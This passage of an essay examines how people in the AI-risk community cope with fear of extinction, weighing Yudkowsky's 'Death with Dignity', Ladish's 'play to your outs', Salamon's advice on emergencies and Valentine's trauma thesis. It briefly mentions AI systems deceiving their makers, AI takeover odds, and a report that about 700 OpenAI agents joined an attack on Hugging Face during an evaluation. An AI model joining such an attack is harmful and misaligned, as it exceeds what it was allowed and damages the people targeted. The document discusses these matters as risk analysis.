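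By that standard, Soares can enjoy his picnic because he isn't thinking about extinction while he eats, and Ruby isn't at fault either. The EA Forum writer's calm is harder to defend, because the writer claims to be at peace while contemplating doom with all the relevant considerations in mind. If a woman said she could think about her son's death in full detail without any pain, you might envy her, but you would probably also wonder whether something had gone wrong.

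Some people feel that letting themselves feel less bad would be a betrayal. In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, acotra writes that many people experienced effective altruism as something like a commandment from God, and that casually throwing off its standards would violate who they are more than continually failing to meet them. That may well be true of giving up the standards, but a person can keep believing that they should help strangers without feeling terrible all weekend, and the strangers are no worse off for it.

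### Righteous anger

One reader of the EA Forum essay accepts that calm can be healthy but thinks some situations call for fury. As a parent, he wants to protect his children from people who carelessly put them at risk. As a researcher, he would rather join a group of equally angry colleagues than feel hopeless alone. He also thinks anger persuades people, because ordinary listeners often conclude that someone who calmly says a technology may kill everybody doesn't believe it. In his view, Yudkowsky argued his case fairly dispassionately for some twenty years, and people told him that if he meant it, he would be calling for a ban. When he did call for one, with military enforcement if necessary, people were appalled.

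The writer replied that anger usually makes him *less* inclined to believe a speaker. He also worried about attracting many vocal supporters who couldn't explain the argument and would make it look bad. The reader conceded that outrage encourages tribalism and bias and can lead to violence, but said that most successful political movements have relied on people who didn't follow every detail.

Neither of them had much evidence, and they were probably imagining different audiences. They disagree almost entirely about whether anger is useful. Srinivasan's point is that this leaves open whether it is fitting, which depends partly on the cause of the danger. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, nobody has wronged you, so you can fittingly be afraid but not angry. If the head of a company thinks its product might kill you and builds it anyway, you may have a real complaint. He could answer that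 he is making a dangerous race slightly safer, and if he is right, anger at him may be misplaced. But if he is wrong and ought to know it, the people he endangers are in something like the position Srinivasan describes, where they have good reason to be furious but may have to stay polite in order to stop him.

### Resolve from an intolerable world

Two of Soares's aims seem to conflict. He wants people to find the world intolerable and draw resolve from that, but he also wants them not to let the state of the world set their mood. In "Transmute guilt into resolve", he tells readers who pass a beggar not to look away, blame a political party or remind themselves that their money would do more good abroad. The last thought may be true, but he thinks it is also a way to escape the pain. He wants them to let themselves feel the pain and turn it into determination, and he says they will find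 dozens of opportunities to do something like this every day.

He can defend most of this by distinguishing a judgement from a feeling. "Intolerable" can mean that something ought not to be accepted or that nobody can bear it, and his argument depends only on the first meaning. He judges the world against a very high standard, so he always has reasons to improve it. This doesn't conflict with judging his options only against one another, which lets him choose one without agonising.

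Resolve can also outlast the feeling that produced it. A man who quits smoking because a scan frightened him doesn't have to feel afraid each time he refuses a cigarette. A year later, he can be in a good mood and still keep to his decision. If his resolve weakens, he might look at the scan again, but he doesn't need to see it every day.

The dozens of daily opportunities are harder to defend. Someone who followed both posts exactly would be in pain many times a day and cheerful in between. Soares apparently recovers fast enough to live like that, but a person who needs an hour to recover from seeing each beggar would spend most of the day grim, which is what he warns against, and would do better to look less often. He wrote the series for people who were wearing themselves out with guilt, and it would have done them little good if resolve exhausted them instead.

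## Working when success looks unlikely

A researcher who thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to survive advanced AI can't expect her work to succeed, and staying cheerful won't give her a reason to do it. Yudkowsky offered a reason on 1 April 2022, in a LessWrong essay announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment (the problem of building AI systems whose aims are compatible with ours) and wasn't even going to try very hard. Since he considered survival out of reach, he argued that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

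The essay's April Fools' Day date confused people. At the end, an imagined reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky says of course it is, then adds that readers have to choose which mental world to live in by figuring out what is true. One of his colleagues later explained, after checking with him and Soares, that only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI hadn't given up, and it didn't require its staff to think about dignity.

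The pessimism was real, and MIRI had reported in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. But Yudkowsky's essay puts humanity's chances of survival at about 0%, a figure his colleague said not to take literally, and others at MIRI were less gloomy. Five MIRI researchers replied to a survey by the colleague in 2021, and they put the chance of AI going disastrously wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* is by a critic who decided to publish because of the essay. The critic thought the essay's near-certainty of death was wrong and would be very damaging if the community adopted it.

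### Dignity as something to aim for

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* treats Yudkowsky's essay as a theory of motivation. People who badly want humanity to survive, but think nothing they do has a decent chance of helping, often do nothing instead of whatever would help most. To act anyway, they could change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Psychology is very hard to change, and Yudkowsky forbids people to change their beliefs to cheer themselves up, so he changes the goal.

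Yudkowsky's main example is Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected Olah's work to produce, at best, a speculative warning that some AI system might be planning to deceive its makers. The company's managers would ask what they could do about it, hear that nobody knew, and carry on. He still thought humanity would die with more dignity this way than if nobody had tried to find out. A researcher who needs to save the world to feel that her work matters will probably be disappointed, but she can make such a warning more likely.

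Yudkowsky measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Bits gained | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

By this measure, the researcher in the last row has achieved as much as the one in the first row, even though the one in the first row raised humanity's chance of survival by about 1,700 times as much. The measure makes sense if many people's efforts build on one another. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. The first project adds only a tenth of a percentage point, while the tenth raises the chance from 34% to 51%. But the tenth project's effect was that large only because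 the other nine came first, so it seems unfair to give it the most credit.

Yudkowsky predicts only a handful of such projects, well short of ten, followed by more bad news and then everyone's death. He says that with enough dignity humanity might survive, but tells readers not to get their hopes up.

Bits may also help people who disagree about the odds of survival talk to each other. Someone who puts survival at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% could agree that a treaty would double the odds, though they would disagree about how many percentage points that would add. One LessWrong commenter found bits useful for this reason. Another was surprised and asked whether bits had ever helped in a real conversation.

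### Where dignity parts from expected value

When each option's effect on the probability of survival is certain, dignity and expected value rank the options in the same order, because log-odds rise whenever probability does. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% beats one that raises it from 1% to 1.5% on either measure.

Measuring a project in bits rather than probability can change how much it seems worth giving up for. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 of them on average, while raising it by 16.7 points saves 1.3 billion. A mother deciding whether to miss most of her daughter's childhood for her work should care about that difference, which a count of bits would hide. Yudkowsky seems to use bits to decide what is worth doing, but something closer to probability to decide how hard to work. He wrote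 that he fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, and burned himself out to some degree. With the odds so much worse, he was taking some time partly off.

The measures can also rank gambles differently, as one reader pointed out. For example, one plan might be equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, while a safer plan would guarantee a 0.5% chance. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But averaging the log-odds of its two outcomes gives the equivalent of about 0.32%, which ranks the safer plan higher.

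The reader noticed an odd consequence. If you have already taken the gamble and somebody offers to tell you the result, your overall chance of survival is 0.55% before you look and either 0.1% or 1% afterwards. The average log-odds after looking are 0.8 bits lower than the log-odds before, so a person trying to maximise her average dignity would refuse to look, even though looking doesn't change the danger. It would be strange for people who pride themselves on facing the facts to adopt a goal that rewards them for avoiding information.

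Yudkowsky replied that people should aim in the long term to raise the probability of survival itself, and use dignity as a short-term guide while that probability is very low. He compared this to a gambler who stakes everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money. She gains slightly on average, but if she does this ten times in a row, she has about a 0.1% chance of not being bankrupt. If she expects more bets later, she should stake a fraction of her money each time and let the gains build up.

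This is a good defence of dignity as a rule of thumb, and including it would have made the essay clearer. It also limits the rule's use, because a gambler placing her last bet has no reason to save money for the next one, and someone with good odds doesn't need a special unit to see that her work matters.

### Playing to your outs

Many readers hated the word "dignity". One wrote that if humanity survived, he wouldn't want to look back and find that dying well had become his goal. Another suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout. But some found the essay a relief. One compared it to falling out of an illusion and noticing your feet on the ground, because you no longer have to pretend the plan will work.

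Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, wrote the best-known alternative, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepts Yudkowsky's goal of maximising the log-odds and says the strategy is the same too, but he objects to how the phrase "dying with dignity" affects people. When he searched for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which made him think of someone peaceful who has stopped fighting.

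In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a woman playing *Magic: The Gathering* will lose on her opponent's second turn from now, however she defends herself. Two of the 30 cards left in her deck could win her the game, but only if she has already weakened her opponent. Defending this turn would look respectable, but she would still lose. If she attacks instead, she has a 2 in 30 chance, or about 7%, of drawing a winning card next turn. Attacking is the right play, even though she will probably lose and the final score may look worse.

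The player knows she is unlikely to win but still tries to. Ladish finds this more motivating than dignity, and says that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning. He also reports that a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly say that every plan would fail. That is a single case, and Ladish admits he is much more confident that his frame works for him than that it works for people in general.

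The card player has a big advantage over a researcher, though, because she knows what is in her deck. One of Ladish's readers wanted anyone using his frame to imagine somebody screaming at them that they will never know all their outs. A researcher who thinks she has found the only way to save the world may ruin a better one she never noticed.

MIRI's own history supports the reader's point. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that persuading people wasn't the main problem, because if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. In 2023, he called in *Time* magazine for a halt to the largest AI training runs. He thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but told an interviewer that it would lack dignity not even to try. Friends also kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were more open to the idea than he had assumed. By April 2024, MIRI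 (2024) had made public communication and policy change its top priority. It had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. A year later, MIRI (2025) still described its work in those terms. Nobody knows whether a government halt is a real possibility, but in 2022 Yudkowsky had more or less ruled it out.

### Planning only for convenient worlds

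Yudkowsky himself objects to this kind of thinking in the original essay. He imagines a reader with a clever scheme that probably won't work, who reasons that if it can't work then everyone is dead anyway, so he may as well assume that it can. Yudkowsky answers that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they would be doomed if it were true, and assume it isn't. Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being right, has a 0.03% chance of planning for the real world. If he does get lucky, it will probably be in some other way, and he won't be ready for it.

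Ladish agrees, and distinguishes these convenient assumptions from things that *have* to go right if humanity is to survive. For example, a researcher might develop a test for whether an AI system is lying, while thinking there is only a 10% chance that companies will use it. If every successful plan would need such a test, she can reasonably build it and leave the rest to others. But she would be planning for a convenient world if she told her funders that companies were sure to use it, or argued that the test would make new laws unnecessary.

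Several readers doubted that people would stay on the right side of this line. One pictured a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way. Yudkowsky also warns in his essay against unethical acts of desperation, and Ladish says his own framing doesn't justify them either. Garrabrant (2022) argues in *Local memes against geometric rationality* that people who expect to lose have a reason to be cautious, because their best hope is that their whole view of the situation is wrong. If it is wrong, it is especially important that they not take big risks based on it.

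A numerical example supports his argument. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of survival, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she is wrong and the true figure is 50%. She has a risky plan that would raise the chance to 1% if it is 0.1%, but lower it to 40% if it is 50%. Overall, her plan reduces the chance of survival from 5.1% to 4.9%. She shouldn't carry it out, even though she is 90% sure that it would multiply humanity's chances by ten.

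Dignity points can mislead her here. The plan gains 3.3 bits if she is right and loses only 0.6 if she is wrong, so it looks excellent if she averages the bits. She needs to calculate the overall probability first, then convert it into bits. I suspect few people who talk about dignity points do this, and the essay contains no instruction to do so.

### What to change in an emergency

Some people in the community had told Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, that they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) replied that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it.

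People can often get more done for a while in ways that leave them worse off later, such as skipping sleep and exercise, running up debts, calling in favours or not cleaning the house. This may be sensible if the deadline is five hours away, but over a year they would probably get more done if they slept.

Suppose a researcher gives up her weekends, her friends and much of her sleep. For 13 weeks she gets 40% more done than usual. After that she is worn out and gets 30% less done than usual for as long as the work lasts. The table shows her output, measured in normal weeks of work.

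| Time until the deadline | At a steady pace | If she sprints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 1 year | 52 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 3 years | 156 weeks | 118 weeks |
| 10 years | 520 weeks | 373 weeks |

With these invented figures, sprinting loses its advantage after about seven months, so a researcher who expects AI to become dangerous in three years, which most people would call a very short timeline, should still take weekends off. If she thinks the deadline is either three months or three years away, she should sprint only if she is at least 88% sure that it is three months.

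The table assumes that she never recovers and that a week's work is equally useful whenever she does it. If a government will decide on an important law next month, she might work very hard until then and take a holiday afterwards. Salamon's reasoning allows for a short emergency like this inside a long one.

Salamon cares even more about whether people know what to do. A man who will lose his home unless he pays the mortgage might sensibly take a dull job with terrible hours, because he knows the money will solve the problem. But Salamon wrote that people didn't know how to make AI safe, whether the period of greatest danger came within a couple of years or more than thirty years later, and that neither timing would surprise her too much. She therefore thought many people wearing themselves out on one approach might help at least as much, even over five years, by building general strengths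 such as scientific knowledge, honesty, deep friendships and practice at finishing projects in groups.

She gives the example of people exhausting themselves in more or less random machine learning internships because AI risk is urgent. An intern like this may find after a year that the work was irrelevant and be too tired to learn anything else. An intern who had kept up her friendships and gone on reading widely would find it easier to change direction.

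Salamon acknowledges that an emergency can also wake people up. A friend of hers who had cancer emerged with a clearer sense of what mattered. She suggests telling the two kinds of change apart by looking at how people live. Someone who has woken up might start exercising, settle an old quarrel and try research that could fail. Signs of borrowing from the future might include relying on stimulants, living in a house nobody would want, and saying there is no time to read a textbook.

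She goes further and doesn't want people to set aside romance or having children for the sake of AI risk. She calls this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. She fears that people who put aside their deepest personal goals lose touch with their ability to care about anything. This fear comes partly from her own experience and partly from watching others. Her claim may be true of many people, but her argument about capacity doesn't establish it. A woman with a three-year deadline and a well-understood task, for example, could have good reason to wait three years before having a baby.

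### The appeal of a three-year deadline

One of Salamon's readers realised that he found emergencies attractive. If there is a fire, you put it out, and you don't have to make difficult choices or feel awkward about the choices you do make.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI. She thinks something similar happens with short timelines. Volunteers who join her often get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a video that might go viral and change many minds within days. They tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously because her strategy will take perhaps three to six years, though it should bring some benefits along the way.

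Many people Elmore knows repeat that they have three years. She thinks it helps them to believe that they only have to keep going until then, when they will either have won or be dead. Some are so exhausted that they begin to see an advantage in dying. She suspects they are avoiding the possibility that the struggle will last much longer, because they would then have to find a way to live with the danger, and they are afraid that they would stop fighting if they did. She recognises the impulse in herself, having felt that her refusal to live normally was somehow holding the danger back, but she says that it wasn't.

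By her account, panic can be a way to avoid facing the facts, even though it looks like facing them. Someone who says "we have three years" has accepted a frightening belief, but may have done so partly to escape a more tiring one. This fits Ruby's suspicion that certainty about doom is easier to live with than doubt.

A reader asked whether Elmore meant that people should give up on the worlds with the shortest timelines. She asked in reply whether her volunteers were working on those worlds or just talking themselves out of work that would take too long. She said that if nothing useful could succeed within three years, people should do things that take longer.

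She is right about that, and the chance of a short timeline has to be very high before it changes the answer. Suppose a protest movement needs five years and then has a 10% chance of winning a good law, while a video has a 1% chance of winning it this year. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will kill everyone within those five years should still join the movement, because it has a 4% chance of succeeding once that risk is included.

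But Elmore's diagnosis is not evidence of how long people have. Some people expect dangerous AI within three years because they have looked carefully at how fast it is improving, and they could be right even if the belief also comforts them. She is also describing people who were impatient with her own organisation, which needs patient volunteers, and they might describe the disagreement differently.

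### Matching the frame to the odds and the time left

Most people who worry about AI don't need a theory of dignity to justify their work, because they can truthfully tell themselves that it might make the difference. The accountant with the four-year-old daughter puts the chance of survival at 80%, and doubling the odds would raise it to 89%. Even the three less gloomy researchers in the MIRI survey gave humanity about a 30% chance, which doubling the odds would raise by about 16 percentage points.

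In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) thinks this is roughly where humanity is. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and had no great insights. He argues that successful projects usually look messy from close up, and that a bed net with holes can still protect against malaria. One of his reasons is weaker now. He was reassured that companies trained their best models mostly to imitate human text, with very little training that rewards results, but companies have since come to rely much more on rewarding results. He had guessed that this might happen, and his broader point doesn't depend on that reason.

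The disagreement affects what people do as well as how they feel. Karnofsky observes that those who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little besides gaining time and finding brilliant researchers. If the odds are better, ordinary measures like computer security, safety standards and a good reputation with regulators are also worth a lot. He suspects that some people prefer the bleaker view because it lets them do research and avoid public relations.

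Dignity is most useful to someone who really puts the chance of survival below about 1%, sees no path to victory, and would otherwise stay in bed. It lets her compare two projects that both look hopeless without deceiving herself. Playing to your outs suits someone who can name a path, say what would have to go right, and notice when the path has closed. If she can't, she is in the position Ladish was in when he wrote. He knew of no outs, so he worked on things an out might require, hoped somebody would find one, and occasionally tried to find one himself.

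How long someone expects the work to last is a separate question from how likely it is to succeed. A campaigner who puts survival at 50% can reasonably go without sleep before a vote on Thursday, while a researcher who puts it at 1% and expects to work for twenty years should take her holidays. People find it hardest to slow down when the deadline seems close and they have no idea what to do, because resting then feels like giving up, but they are unlikely to think of a plan while they are tired.

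## Whether the fear reflects the danger or the person

Elmore suspects that some of her volunteers believe in a three-year deadline partly because it spares them a longer struggle. Valentine, who joined the rationality community in 2011, had made a much broader claim in a 2022 LessWrong essay, "Here's the exit". He argued that people's terror about AI is really an older feeling, which the community teaches them to mistake for a view about the world.

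### An old terror with a new object

Valentine compares the terror to alcoholism. An alcoholic may drink to numb a feeling he can't stand, such as a sense of inadequacy. Drinking doesn't remove the cause, so the feeling comes back and he drinks again. Valentine thinks many people on LessWrong use thoughts of the apocalypse in the same way, to keep their attention off an old pain they carry in their bodies. These people also alarm one another, and alarming ideas spread, so the community accumulates many of them.

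He says repeatedly that AI may really be dangerous, but he argues that people in this state can't see the danger clearly and will probably make it worse. He suggests noticing when thoughts of AI come up, stopping for a few seconds to feel what the body is doing, and then carrying on. He learned this after coming close to suicide himself.

His evidence is thin. He points out that the same mass shooting makes some people sad and others fall apart, so the difference must lie in the people. That is surely right, but it explains only why one person is more frightened than another. Two passengers on a plane with a burning engine may also differ in how frightened they are, even though both are in danger.

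He also argues that the body's emergency response exists for dangers that require action within minutes, and that if your heart races over anything slower, you are hallucinating. One reader answered with the example of a man locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds the five-digit code for the door. At one code per second, trying them all takes nearly 28 hours. No single minute decides whether he lives, but he has good reason to be afraid. Another reader replied that panic would only make him worse at trying codes. Both readers are right, because the man's fear can fit his situation even if it doesn't help him escape.

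A commenter called gjm gave probably the best reply, rejecting Valentine's claim that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in an illusion. gjm would have considered the essay very valuable if it had said that *some* people's terror comes from a pain unconnected with AI, and had told them how to check.

The other comments mostly support gjm's view. One reader wished they had had the essay in 2018, when they were spiralling badly. Another said that they experienced nothing like this and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. A third worried about being too calm, so they pictured doom on purpose to see whether their belief in it was fake, and felt a kind of meditative sadness. Perhaps the most useful report came from someone who recognised their old self in the essay and thought the advice would have helped them enormously. This person no longer lived that way but still thought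 AI might kill everyone, which suggests that their belief had not depended on terror.

Valentine could discount some of these reports, because he had written that the urge to ask about the "real" AI problem comes from the addiction. This makes his claim very hard to test, since any objection can count as another symptom.

### When the cause of a belief matters

Suppose a man dreams that his boiler explodes and starts to worry about it. The dream is a bad reason to worry, but if an engineer then finds a gas leak, the man should leave the house, even though his worry began with a dream. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting a belief because of what caused it, without considering the evidence for it.

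Yudkowsky (2008) admits in *The Genetic Fallacy* that the fallacy looks strange, because the cause of a belief surely has something to do with its reliability. We trust a chess computer's move, for example, because we know how the program searches, even though we can't check the search ourselves. But people go on collecting evidence, and the original cause may be only a small part of what now supports the belief. *The Genetic Fallacy* therefore warns against trying to settle technical questions by psychoanalysing the people involved: "If technical arguments exist, they get priority." It also tells people to be very suspicious if they still hold early ideas from a source they have since rejected.

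The cause of a fear matters more when someone treats the fear as evidence. How much the fear should count depends on how much more likely it was to arise if the danger is real than if it isn't. The odds of danger after noticing the fear are the earlier odds multiplied by P(fear | danger) / P(fear | no danger). Suppose a woman would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% based on everything else she knows, and then takes her fear into account.

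| Chance she would be afraid if the danger is real | Chance she would be afraid if it isn't | Her estimate after counting the fear |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

In the last row, she would have been afraid whatever the facts, so her fear isn't evidence either way. She should ignore it and return to her estimate of 10%, not drop to zero. If Valentine is right about her, her fear was a bad reason to believe in the danger, but her other reasons are unaffected.

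She makes the same mistake if she raises her estimate because everyone at a party was terrified, when they would have been terrified however large or small the danger was. She also learns nothing about the danger from the calm of someone who would shrug at any warning.

### A date for checking

Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) made a gentler version of the argument, and at least two readers who had disliked the first essay said so. He suggested that many very clever people might carry a trauma from before they could speak, perhaps because nobody held them. In his account, they have no words for the trauma, so it affects how they see the whole world. They express their pain by describing a horrifying world, as a baby would by crying. Their friends agree that it is horrifying, which feels a little like being heard but gives no comfort, so next time they describe something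 worse. Valentine said he wasn't attached to the details, and he offered no data on anyone's childhood.

He got part of the idea from his parents, who remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation. When people later worried about the Y2K computer bug or the Mayan calendar, his parents thought, "This again." His father believed that people were projecting their fear of their own deaths. This list of past fears is a good reason to distrust the public's sense of doom, but it could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

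A friend of Valentine's compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but keeps returning to where it started. Several notes an octave apart climb together, and as the top one fades out, a new one fades in at the bottom. Valentine suspected that AI doom would likewise always seem closer and worse than it had the year before.

So he proposed a check in January 2028, 31 months after he wrote. He said that if the situation then felt "basically like it does today", people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Investors give the order in advance because they may not trust their judgement when the price falls. He picked the date largely because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI far surpasses humans within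 about three years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the January 2028 date made little sense. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and hardly any of them expected something terrible by 2028. If nothing terrible had happened by then, that would fit what they had already said. Another reader predicted that both sides would then feel vindicated, Valentine because nobody had changed their mind and everyone else because nothing had contradicted them.

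Valentine wondered whether *AI 2027* had used such an early date to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. By the summer of 2025 he put the even-odds date at the end of 2028, about a year later than his estimate from the previous year. He said it was psychologically very nice to have his timelines lengthening, which they hadn't done between 2020 and 2024. For at least one prominent forecaster, then, the dates have moved in both directions, and his mood seems to have followed them.

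Other readers objected that when AI arrives and how dangerous it is are separate questions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and a 10% chance that a real danger would cause a catastrophe by January 2028. If none has happened by then, she should lower her 50% to about 47%. The decisive test would be to build a superintelligence and see what it does, which one reader compared to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. The same reader named some milder signs that would be reassuring, such as AI progress needing even more computing power than the current trend suggests, or algorithms improving slowly despite ever better AI programmers.

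One reader found the talk of trauma too close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to the error. Valentine denied it, saying that he was trying to distinguish a world that is heading for doom from one in which frightened people project their terror onto it, and that he couldn't tell which world he was in even from a compelling argument for doom. A reader pointed out that the two aren't mutually exclusive, since people can be terrified and doomed, terrified and safe, or doomed and calm. The underlying question is whether there will be a catastrophe, and terror matters only because it may distort people's answers.

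I think this is the right way to divide the question, and Valentine partly accepted it. He still held that if people can't see clearly, they have to deal with that first. He stopped treating 2028 as a clean test once he learned how few predictions it would contradict, though he found it suspicious that nobody could offer him a test earlier than the 2030s.

Events since June 2025 have made the phrase "basically like it does today" harder to apply. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks can measure. In August, METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.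 Valentine expected the situation to feel worse whatever happened, so the fact that few people would say it feels the same now is weak evidence that the danger has grown. The measurements and the break-in are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's mood, and they suggest that at least part of the growing alarm comes from AI itself. How large a part is still unknown, and the check isn't due for more than a year.

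### Moods that whole societies share

Valentine looks for the source of the fear in people's early lives, while others look for it in history. The philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the idea of an "existential mood" in *Human Extinction* (2024) and applied it to AI in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026). An existential mood is a public mood that arises from what people take for granted about whether humanity can die out, how likely that is, whether it is becoming more likely, whether it could happen soon, and what would cause it.

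For most of Western history, according to Torres, practically everyone assumed humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought all humans would disappear but return in the world's next cycle. Christians expected the world as we know it to end, but believed humanity would survive because souls are immortal. People began to doubt humanity's indestructibility only in the nineteenth century. In the early 1850s, physicists recognised that the second law of thermodynamics meant the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, and by 1903 Bertrand Russell was writing that everything humans had made would certainly be ruined.

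This history partly answers Valentine's parents. Many generations have expected a great catastrophe, but on Torres's account most of them couldn't have feared that humanity would vanish for good. A mood can also follow from a discovery. Victorian physicists were gloomy because of the second law of thermodynamics, and they were right that the Earth won't stay habitable forever. The medieval confidence that God would never let humanity die out was just as much a mood, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's premise that nothing guarantees a good outcome. Knowing which answers an age takes for granted doesn't show whether they are correct, or explain why tobyj woke with a sense of doom while the researcher he met at a party stayed cheerful.

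Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, compares people who dread AI with people who dread climate change. Both groups know the relevant science and think humans are causing the danger, but they hardly overlap. He thinks no facts we are likely to discover could dispel either dread. He contrasts this with the eighteenth century, when readers of Newton wondered whether the planets might eventually collide. Astronomers and mathematicians then found that the solar system was more stable than people had hoped, and the dread faded.

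Schliesser attributes the modern dread to people's circumstances rather than their temperament. For climate change, he blames disagreement over who should pay and what sort of society people want. For AI, he points to the prospect that AI systems will build their own successors in ways humans can't follow in time to intervene. If he is right, the fear lasts because the problem does. His comparison with climate change is also a reason not to treat a persistent fear as irrational, since the planet is measurably warming regardless of how anyone feels about it.

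He probably goes too far in saying that no likely facts could help. Kokotajlo felt better when his timelines lengthened, and the reader who listed reassuring signs had specific discoveries in mind. But Schliesser doesn't explain the curious lack of overlap between the two groups. If people simply followed the evidence, many of the same scientifically literate people might worry about both dangers. They mostly worry about only one, which suggests that the people around them have a good deal of influence on which danger they fear.

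### Who joins

A community focused on catastrophe will attract people who tend to expect one. Valentine guesses that LessWrong has long drawn in people with a particular mixture of early pain, ways of coping and opportunities. His explanation is speculative, but the community could attract people of a certain temperament even if he is wrong about their childhoods.

Suppose 10,000 people read the case for AI risk, and 2,000 of them are anxious by nature. If 10% of the anxious readers and 1% of the others join the community, it gains 200 anxious members and 80 calmer ones. About 71% of the new members are then anxious, compared with 20% of the readers. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the case is sound. If a newcomer finds that nearly everyone in the community is worried, that is much weaker evidence about AI than about who joined.

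Members also influence one another after they join. One of Valentine's readers thought the real attraction was company, because people who work on something most of the world ignores are lonely, and worrying together about short timelines gives them something to share, like "huddling around the fire". Another reader thought the end of the world gives people an excellent excuse to neglect chores such as doing the dishes. The essay *varieties of doom* suggests that people who dread losing their place among others can express it as terror about misinformation or the end of democracy. If so, people may join different movements to express the same feeling.

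Besides selecting people, communities give some forecasts more attention than others. *AI 2027* had its own website with animations, and somebody made a video of it, while forecasts of AI in the late 2030s got nothing comparable. Habryka agreed that the coverage was biased towards short timelines, but thought this was partly excusable because people have to act now if AI is coming very soon. Another reader replied that even if short timelines deserve extra attention, being more exciting is unlikely to get them exactly the right amount.

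However, selection can't be the whole explanation. It explains agreement inside the community, but the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, most of whom are presumably outside it, also gave a median of 10%. Selection could explain roughly the gap between that and the 25% at the Summit on Existential Security, though people at the summit have also read more about the problem. Anxious people are also sometimes right. One commenter recalled people telling him to stop worrying about Covid at the start of the pandemic, including a woman who said he looked fine and would be healthier if he didn't think about it.

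### Observations that would help

If the fear works like a Shepard tone, the predicted date should move back by about a year every year, so that powerful AI is always ten years away. But the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have moved their date for machines outperforming people at every task almost two decades earlier. Even a date that kept moving back wouldn't prove bias. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely every year, with even odds of one within a decade, should say "ten years" whenever she is asked, until it happens. If she is right, there is a one-in-eight chance of no breakthrough in 30 years. Three decades of "ten years away" should therefore make people suspicious of her model, but not certain that she is projecting.

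A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested looking at what people choose to discuss. He thought that timelines matter much less to any plan than the emotion they provoke would suggest, and that research into what goes on inside AI models matters more. A community driven by emotion should therefore talk too much about timelines. His impression was that most people in AI safety lean that way, but that a second group engages with the problem for strategic reasons. Someone could check this by counting posts and hours, but people would first have to agree on how much attention each subject deserves. People may also discuss timelines more because it is easier to have an opinion about them than about the inside of a neural network.

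Another reader proposed measuring people's moods with a standard questionnaire, or their heart rates with a smartwatch, before and after they come to believe in the danger. Researchers could learn more by recruiting people who already believe in it, offering half of them therapy immediately while the other half wait, and asking everyone for their p(doom) at the beginning and end. If the treated group felt much better and gave much lower estimates, distress had probably been raising their estimates. If they felt better but their estimates didn't change, Valentine would be wrong about most of them.

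Even a large fall in estimates wouldn't show that the lower ones were more accurate, since people who feel better may just think about the subject less. To find out, researchers would have to ask frightened and calm people to forecast events that will be settled within a year or two, such as how models will score on a particular test or whether an AI system will break into another company's computers. If the frightened forecasters kept predicting more than happened, their fear would be distorting their judgement, but if the calm ones kept predicting too little, their calm would need explaining.

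## What psychology finds about fear, hope and action

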